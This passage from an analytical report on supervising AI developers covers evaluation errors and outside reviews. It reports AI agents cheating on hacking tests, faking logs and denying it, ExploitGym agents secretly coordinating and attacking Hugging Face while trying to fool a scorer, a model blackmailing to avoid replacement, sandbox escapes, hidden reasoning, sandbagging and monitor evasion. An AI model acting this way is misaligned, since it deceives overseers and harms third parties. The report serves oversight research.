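Politicians can also make supervisors lenient, without any help from the firm's staff. In January 2006 the banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain commercial property lending, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many with heavy losses on such loans. Tarullo explains that hardly anyone has an interest in strict supervision while times are good. He cites research using confidential ratings, which found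 that examiners were more permissive during expansions and stricter after a crisis. If AI supervision followed that pattern, supervisors would be most lenient during a run of successful releases.

In his paper on supervising AI developers, Wills lists remedies that other industries have tried, such as moving supervisors to a different firm at least every five years. Nuclear inspectors can spend at most seven years at one site. Rotation breaks up friendships, but it also removes people who have just learned how the company works. A bank changes slowly enough for a newcomer to catch up, but at an AI developer that replaces its models every few months, it would be better to stagger the moves so that some of the team always stays.

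Cooling-off periods directly address the Riggs problem. They would be expensive in AI because experts barred from working for frontier developers have few comparable jobs, so a regulator would probably have to pay them during the ban. A ban limited to the developer they supervised, like the one in banking, would deter fewer applicants.

In a horizontal examination, such as the Fed's stress tests, one team examines the same question at every firm. The team is less likely to grow attached to any one firm, and a lenient judgement stands out next to the others. Horizontal examinations also find problems that a team assigned to one firm would miss because it has no other firms to compare it with. For example, Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured deposits were far above the industry average, but seemed unremarkable to people who saw them every day.

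Peer review has outsiders check the supervisors or the firms. After Three Mile Island, US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams that include staff from other plants to inspect and grade each site. The companies have a strong reason to be frank with one another, since an accident at any plant could close them all. AI developers share some of that interest, but they also compete fiercely, and a rival's engineers could learn valuable secrets from an evaluation. Reviewers from another country's AI institute would be safer.

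Wills also suggests giving responsibility to more than one agency, moving some work off-site, hiring people with different views and appointing a devil's advocate. Evidence for most of these remedies is thin. The best argument for a second agency comes from bank supervision, where disagreement between federal and state examiners revealed leniency that neither would have noticed alone. None of the personnel rules would have helped much at Davis-Besse, where senior officials decided to wait. A better remedy for that kind of pressure is to make officials record their reasons when they overrule staff, and to let an inspector general read them.

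### Successes that nobody investigates

Inquiries into disasters are a biased sample of supervision. Tarullo points out that nobody knows how many banks survived because a supervisor intervened in time, since the public usually sees inside the process only after a failure. Similarly, no committee holds hearings when an inspector persuades a nuclear plant's operator to replace a worn valve. Investigators also know the outcome, which can make a decision that seemed difficult at the time look foolish. They choose which facts to report, and an agency that reviews itself may protect some of its people.

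Natural experiments can partly correct for this. In the 1980s the office that supervised savings institutions in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its staff stayed behind. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche compared the institutions that lost their examiners with similar ones elsewhere. The institutions that were examined less took more risk, and more of them failed. The region's economy was also in trouble, though the comparison allowed for local conditions. The study is good evidence that ordinary examination prevents some failures, even if a supervisor can't identify which ones.

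The industries also differ in how well people understand their dangers. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors could have worked out the loss on its bonds with simple arithmetic. When boric acid appeared on the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, engineers already knew that it corrodes steel, and the inspectors could have looked it up. An examiner who finds something strange in an AI evaluation transcript has no such reference and may have to ask the developer what it means.

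## Experiments: where measurements of dangerous capabilities go wrong

Researchers have started to measure how wrong tests of AI models can be. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out the reasoning behind most evaluations. Testers can't ask a model to carry out a real attack, so they give it a substitute task, and if it fails, they infer that it couldn't carry out the attack either. This inference holds only if the attack requires the skill that the substitute tests and the testers got the model to perform at its best.

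An experiment can show that one of these conditions failed in a particular case, and by how much, but not how often developers make the same mistake, because the researchers choose the models and tasks, often to make an error easy to see.

### Written tests and a real laboratory

By the middle of 2025, AI models were beating virologists on written tests. Jasper Götting and colleagues, who designed a test of virology questions with images, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on it, about twice the experts' average.

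That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether such models would help beginners in a laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety classifiers switched off. The researchers had chosen these models because they scored highly on written biology tests.

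The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training but no instruction in technique, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

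| Share completing the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

A regulator who judged these models by their scores on written tests would therefore have overestimated how much they helped novices finish the work. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners, unlike experts, often can't spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. The models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

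The models did help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The written tests may be a better guide to what a trained team could do, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger than those in the trial. So the trial is good evidence against treating a written score as a measure of help to novices, but it shows little about how dangerous a model such as Mythos 5.1 is.

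A badly chosen test can also understate danger. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model may reach a harmful result by a route that doesn't need the skill the testers measured. They consider this especially hard to rule out for models acting on their own, which might find methods no human would think of. Either way, outside experts can often spot the problem from a published report that describes the test.

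### Too few people and too few attempts

The result of the laboratory trial is imprecise because so few people finished. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like theirs would have only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

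The researchers later combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A company could quote the earlier analysis to reassure people or this one to alarm them. The difference in growing cells was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%), but narrowly missed significance in the whole group.

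These choices are less worrying here because the researchers had committed to a main outcome in advance. They lowered the pass mark for the virus task fivefold after the study ended, to allow for the limited materials they had supplied. But they didn't yet know which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have picked the mark to produce a particular result.

Tests without human participants have a similar problem. If a model has a probability p of succeeding at each independent attempt, the chance that it fails all n attempts is (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail eight attempts in a row 66% of the time, and fifty in a row 8% of the time. Testers who stopped after eight attempts would usually report that the model couldn't do the task.

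An attacker can try a task many times, so a test that allows only a few attempts can understate the danger. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues gave a coding model a set of real software problems and found that it solved 15.9% of them in one attempt, but 56% at least once in 250 attempts. They used automatic checks to identify the successes. A hacker can often do something similar by seeing whether a break-in worked, while a weapons team would have to test each suggestion in a laboratory. Testing with too few attempts therefore probably understates the danger more in hacking than in biology.

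Random variation in scores can make a model seem more or less capable than it is. If a published report gives the number of attempts, readers can work out the uncertainty. Only the logs would show whether the company ran the test several times and reported the most convenient score.

### Weak elicitation

The novices may also have gotten less help from the models than they could have. Some barely used them, while others used as many as 1.4 million tokens, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But the heavier users had no more success growing cells. Hong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because the models couldn't have helped much more or because four hours of training in how to use them was too short, and they warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

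To study weak elicitation, Felix Hofstätter and colleagues trained models in 2025 to conceal a skill, then compared ways of recovering it. Careful prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only further training worked for the type of model that was hardest to elicit. Testers who relied on prompts in that case would have reported that the skill was missing. The experiment was deliberately hard, and skills may be easier to elicit from a model that merely refuses dangerous requests.

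Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say that external evaluators can often send a model questions and read its answers but not retrain it or look inside it. The UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that such limits cause testers to miss dangerous capabilities, and that limits on the number of queries can prevent statistically significant results. Their argument is convincing, but they don't measure how much testers miss.

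Weak elicitation nearly always makes a model seem less dangerous than it is. Anthropic acknowledged in its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of sabotage capabilities. Readers can tell from this caveat that the model may be more capable than the tests showed, but not by how much. To judge that, they would need logs of what the testers tried, how long they spent and whether they retrained the model.

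### Leaked answers and shortcuts

A model can also do well on a test because its training data included the questions, in which case the score overstates what the model can do. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match a widely used public set. Some models' accuracy was as much as 8% lower on the new problems, although the leading models showed little difference. Weapons research is very different from school arithmetic, so the effect could be larger or smaller there. The developer can check by searching its training data for the test questions, but an outsider with only the published score cannot.

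Models that work as agents can find the answers during the test. The UK AI Security Institute ran five OpenAI and Anthropic models 475 times each on hacking tasks in simulated computer systems, where the goal was to find a hidden string of text. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) reports that all five broke the rules in some runs, ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models searched the web for solutions, probed the evaluation software and attacked systems outside the task.

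GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of its runs. If all of these had counted as successes, cheating would have added 14 percentage points to its score. The actual increase was probably smaller, since some attempts to cheat presumably failed. However, the institute regards its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed cases.

Throwing out the runs with cheating creates the opposite error, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Some ways of cheating are themselves dangerous capabilities. On one task that was impossible because the institute had set it up wrongly, a model ran code on an outside service and used it to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. A score of zero for that run would be accurate but would leave out this attempt, which was the most important thing that happened.

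Auditors can't rely on models to report their own cheating. When the institute questioned them, they described their conduct as wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Auditors therefore need the full record of each run, including every command and network connection. Even with that record, people and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting cheating, as Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. That benchmark instead plants shortcuts in its tasks and uses software to detect when a model takes one.

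Cheating rates vary widely between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

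Gray Swan uses ordinary tasks and defines cheating broadly, so its figures can't be used to estimate the error in any finding about weapons. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using. The figures also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's separate benchmark.

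Still, the differences are large enough to guide an auditor, who should read many more logs for a model that cheats in half its runs than for one that cheats in one run out of a hundred. The auditor shouldn't rely on a developer's reputation, because two of Google's models have cheating rates of 8.0% and 62.8%. The UK institute found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thinks that how developers train their models matters a great deal.

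### Models that recognise a test

AI models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real case 83% of the time. People scored 0.92. In the commentary *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz writes that Google's October 2026 model of that name recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, but that the evidence on whether this changed its results is mixed.

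Models can behave very differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional office scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The researchers didn't control which conclusion the model reached, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. But if recognition explains even half of the gap, a test that a model recognises would badly understate the risk of misconduct.

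This evidence is about what a model tends to do, which matters most for findings on loss of control. It is less informative about whether a model has enough knowledge to help make a weapon. Models can also underperform deliberately, which would cause tests to understate their capabilities in any area.

Regulators can't tell from published scores whether a model recognised the test, unless the developer also looked for signs of this and reported them. The model's written reasoning is the obvious place to look, though the signs may be rare. Mowshowitz's *Misaligned!* quotes Apollo Research on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. In about one or two of every thousand runs, the model reasoned that its actions might become training data and so change it. At that rate, someone who read 100 transcripts would have roughly an 86% chance of seeing no example.

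### Training that removes the evidence

Written reasoning is useful to an auditor only if training hasn't taught the model to leave things out of it. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which training taught a model to do this by accident. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

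Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model (quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng 2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

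Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts. It would have taken 112 of them silently. By the end it would have taken 1,260, about 459 of them silently, which is four times as many silent shortcuts as at the start. It would still have mentioned about 800, so a careful reader of the logs could have caught most of the 1,260. But someone who tracked only how often the suspicious words appeared would have concluded that the problem was shrinking quickly.

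In a comparable run where whatever applied the penalty no longer had access to the model's reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. That makes the penalty a likely cause of the fall in mentions. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model, or how often developers make this mistake without noticing. Google deserves some credit for publishing the case, and it says it avoids training its models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning.

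This error understates danger and is the hardest to detect from outside. Both a published report and the complete evaluation logs would show less talk of cheating, whether the model rarely takes shortcuts or has learned not to mention them. An auditor can't tell which is true without records of how the developer trained the model, in particular what the penalties covered and whether they could affect its reasoning.

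## Observation: what outside reviews of developers have seen so far

Developers have already invited a few outsiders, most of them from METR, to read records of this kind, including models' raw reasoning and test results for unreleased models. None of these reviews covered a whole evaluation system, but several came close enough to show what an auditor could learn in a few days or weeks and what developers prefer to withhold.

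### The evaluation that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a published collection of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

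OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) traced the trouble to tasks with no honest solution. In roughly 30–40% of ExploitGym's programs, the specified flaw does not lead to the flag. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these tasks noticed that many agents were downloading software from the same internal store and that it could create folders there. It put a request for help in a folder's name. Within hours more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board, and by 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

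The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it for full marks, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained the flag. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. Some tried to search private files on Hugging Face for details of the scorer. One found working login credentials on the internet on 10 July, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. The attack faded on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment. The investigators could only guess why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

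The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They revised their report substantially each time, so a two-day review would have missed a good deal. They took no payment. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the message board, about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, and roughly $400,000 of free model use to analyse them. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions in some depth.

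At first Wijk and colleagues had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. Later they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for contact with the message board. To check whether any transcripts were missing, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Regulators should copy this method because it tests whether a developer's files are complete without relying on the developer's word.

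The investigators also could not question the main model, an internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. There was far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to help read it, although copies of that model made up the other 5% of the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that they caught only later, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

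At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries. Agents had learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious trials, but the investigators could not rule out more convincing ones. An auditor who relies on logs needs some that the agents cannot alter.

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and, in practice, to a single week. The agreement excluded the company's safeguards, its response to the incident, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The investigators kept the right to describe the terms, and said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. One such note concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model.

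Readers who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong complained that the team was too small and its scope too narrow. One argued that the work shouldn't be called independent because OpenAI controlled the text and any future invitation. That criticism seems too harsh, given how unflattering the findings were. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted the 700 attackers with the earlier belief that there had been one or two.

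The complaint about scope is fair, though, because the review did not cover what matters most to a regulator, OpenAI's decision to restart after a pause. By 26 June, agents had gained administrator access to the software store and were leaving one another messages there. Their traffic caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI began a security investigation, paused some evaluations and switched to a clean copy of the store, then approved a restart on 7 July. Within a day the agents were communicating again. An examiner would want to know who approved the restart, whether they knew about the earlier messages, and what they thought would prevent more.

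An auditor also has to check how safely a developer runs its tests, since this test harmed another company. For hacking tests, that includes checking what the agents can reach, who watches them, how quickly someone can stop them, and whether the tasks have solutions. OpenAI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards for the evaluation. Doing so helps testers see what a model can do, but it also makes the test more dangerous, so the barriers around the agents have to be stronger.

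Some developers now test directly whether their models will escape a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which they could solve only by getting out. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than earlier Claude models did, so some of the improvement may disappear when it thinks it isn't being tested.

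### METR's reviews of risk reports

When METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, it examines an argument the company has already written. This is closer to auditing a finding, although the reviewer starts from the developer's framing of the problem.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge what the redactions would hide from the public. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by the company's models was very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's February 2026 claim that its models posed very little catastrophic risk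 by automating research and development. A regulator should treat an unsupported finding as a failure of the evaluation system even if the finding turns out to be right.

The terms of these reviews vary a great deal, even between reviews of the same company. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

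METR had much deeper access to the company when it examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold Anthropic had set itself as the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. In August Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly have exceeded that factor. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

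METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. From 12 August to 29 October, it had access to data on training and computing power, scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It estimated that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. In informal polls, employees had estimated an effect on their own work of up to twelvefold. METR gave those answers very little weight because people had answered quickly and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

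METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the assessment. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. His argument is reasonable, and it is also a good reason to involve a regulator, who could read the evidence and have a second team check METR's interpretation without publishing any of it.

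Four days after METR's report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and maintained that use of the model did not double its rate of progress. The next day it updated the filing for its planned share sale. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic says it has met the threshold because of what it expects from future models. METR may have influenced that decision, but the sequence alone does not prove it. A company can be sued over a misleading filing, which gives it a reason to be candid that it may not have when writing a system card, so examiners should read both.

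METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents might act against the companies that use them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated. Each company received a private report and could decide which non-public evidence METR published, but none had editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across the major companies and now wants developers to log such incidents systematically.

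A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI to test the software that monitors the company's agents. According to METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they would cover a model's written reasoning. An auditor who only read the design documents might not have discovered how much the monitoring depends on that reasoning.

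### Testing by governments

Government testers generally see less of a company's internal argument, but they can run their own tests. In November 2024, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both had other names at the time. They had limited time before the model's release to test its skills in biology, hacking and software development. The American team also found that publicly known tricks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

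In September 2025, OpenAI described closer cooperation with CAISI and the British institute. CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI's engineers at first considered useless to an attacker. CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI itself, and the combined attack worked in about half of its attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It also gave the British institute models without certain safeguards and access to the reasoning of its safety monitor. The institute sent more than a dozen reports of ways around the protections against biological misuse.

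This is strong evidence that government testers can find faults a developer has missed, though we know about these faults mainly because OpenAI chose to publicise them. The testers were looking for weaknesses in safeguards, which are easy to confirm once found, rather than judging whether OpenAI had correctly assessed what its models could do.

Outside testers may also see a different model from the one the public gets. METR's pre-release test of Mythos 5.2 used an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary, which partly repeats Anthropic's own results. One of those results is that the model solved most of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of academic work. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz suspects that METR could run only a few tests of its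 own.

### Grades for published reports

Other outsiders assess only what developers publish. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, had a panel of experts grade seven developers in July 2025. It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm, and no company scored above C+ overall. The following month Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. Developers who follow it state, for example, how they elicited the model's abilities and how people performed on the same test.

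MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examines only the finding that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, Anthropic's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. It notes that Anthropic relied heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. As far as MCNAIR knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 was the RNA design task, which Anthropic introduced in May.

Grades like these can embarrass a developer into disclosing more, but they mostly measure disclosure, so a company can score well by fully describing a bad test. Nobody who graded Anthropic's August report from the public version could have known that the private version expressed less confidence in the factor of two.

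### Who lets reviewers in

Outside reviewers have seen non-public records only when a developer agreed. Developers that expect a bad result can refuse, so ordinary practice is probably worse than these reviews suggest. Much of the detailed evidence comes from one developer, Anthropic. xAI, whose Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of Gray Swan's tests, was not one of the four participants in METR's Frontier Risk Report.

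Developers also choose what outsiders review. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing the speed of Anthropic's research, but none of these reviewers had comparable access to a finding on biological weapons, the kind that most needs an outside check. When Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discussed the August risk report, Anthropic's trust had not asked for an outside review of it.

The reviewers also depend on developers to invite them back. To their credit, they have still published unwelcome conclusions, but nobody knows what they might have written if their access had been guaranteed.

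### The finding on Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams used the model for up to 16 hours, some working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and others on rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

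By that measure, the model's help had nearly doubled. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model still cited papers with only superficial relevance and mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. These are serious weaknesses in a model that is supposed to replace a world-leading specialist, and they make Anthropic's conclusion plausible.

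Mowshowitz agreed with the finding, but he had no access to the underlying records, so his agreement adds little evidence. His criticism is more useful. So far each new model has done somewhat better than the last, but he expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses and suddenly make them much more capable. He doubts that this method would reveal such a jump in advance. A jump might not require a new model. If a team supplied the judgement that Mythos 5.2 lacks, or built better tools for it, the finding could become wrong months after the release.

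Teams in the exercise reported significant operational difficulties with tools, and Anthropic wrote that these did not necessarily come from the model's limitations. A low feasibility score might therefore partly reflect poor software. A regulator would need the following records to check the finding.

| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| The plan for the exercise, with the date of every change | Whether Anthropic decided beforehand what result would mean that the model had crossed CB-2 |
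| Each grader's scores, reasons and instructions | Whether the graders agreed, and what kept feasibility at 3 or below |
| Full transcripts and logs of technical faults | How much better the teams might have done with working tools, and whether the model suspected a test |
| Results for similar teams without the model, and for teams helped by a world-leading specialist | Whether the exercise can detect the kind of help that CB-2 describes |
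| Scores for earlier snapshots and stronger unreleased models | Whether ability is rising steadily or in jumps |
| Complete reports from outside testers, including which version they used | Whether their results apply to the model that Anthropic released |
| Drafts and minutes of the final decision | Who disagreed, and why the others overruled them |

Anthropic may not have all of these. The comparison with a world-leading specialist would be expensive, since such people are rare. But without that comparison, a score of 3 out of 10 is hard to interpret. If a team with a real specialist would also have scored 3 after 16 hours, the exercise could not have shown that a model had crossed the threshold.

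## How an examination of an evaluation system would proceed

An examiner who obtained the records on Mythos 5.2 would have to decide what to read first, what to accept without checking and what to test again. Researchers have separately proposed most of the steps below, and outside reviewers have tried some of them on AI developers. The steps are ordered roughly from least to most expensive, except that interviews can start early.

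| Step | Who proposed it | Tried on an AI developer by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer declares and justifies the assumptions behind its tests | Barnett and Thiergart | In part, through a checklist for OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| The examiner reviews the work of internal audit | Adapted from *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* | In part, at Anthropic |
| The examiner traces a reported result back to the raw logs | Brundage and colleagues | In part, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
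| The examiner reruns a sample of the developer's tests | Brundage and colleagues | Only on paper, as far as published reviews show |
| The examiner tries stronger elicitation | Charnock and colleagues | In part, but without full access to a model's internals |
| All developers get the same undisclosed tasks | Adapted from bank supervision | Outsiders have run the same tests on several companies' models, but have not compared the companies' own testers |
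| The examiner interviews staff | Brundage and colleagues | Yes |
| The examiner records findings with deadlines | Adapted from bank supervision | Recommendations yes, binding deadlines no |

### Declared assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart would have the developer start by listing what has to be true for its tests to show that a model is safe, with its reasons for believing each item. For an existing model, the list would include at least three assumptions: that the developer has thought of all the relevant ways to cause harm, that a model that fails the substitute task would also fail the real one, and that the testers got the model to perform at its best. The developer would publish the list unless doing so would be dangerous, and outside experts would review it.

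For the finding that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, the list might include the assumption that a team unable to produce a feasible plan in 16 hours could not produce one in six months. It might also include the assumption that better software would not have raised the feasibility scores much. Both look doubtful once written down, so an examiner would know to start with them.

A developer that uses today's tests to predict the next model's abilities has to make more assumptions. It might watch for a warning sign, such as basic hacking skill, that should appear before the dangerous ability does. This works only if the sign appears early enough in training for someone to run a test before the dangerous ability develops. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently predict how large the gap between the two will be, or whether there will be one.

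They would stop a developer from continuing if it could not justify its assumptions. They also think many of the assumptions can't be justified today, especially for models that act on their own. A regulator who applied the rule strictly would therefore halt much of frontier development at once, which some people would welcome. A regulator who did not want to go that far, or had no power to, could still use the list of assumptions to plan the examination, starting with the weakest.

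Developers could respond with boilerplate. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), which proposes a similar document called a Validity Case, warns that filling in a checklist cannot establish that a measurement supports a claim. But in a trial with OpenAI, the company's answers to an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5 made METR more confident that METR's own test results were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). When METR later asked Anthropic for similar assurances, its follow-up questions helped the company notice internal miscommunication about whether its training methods made the model's reasoning harder to monitor.

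### The company's own checks

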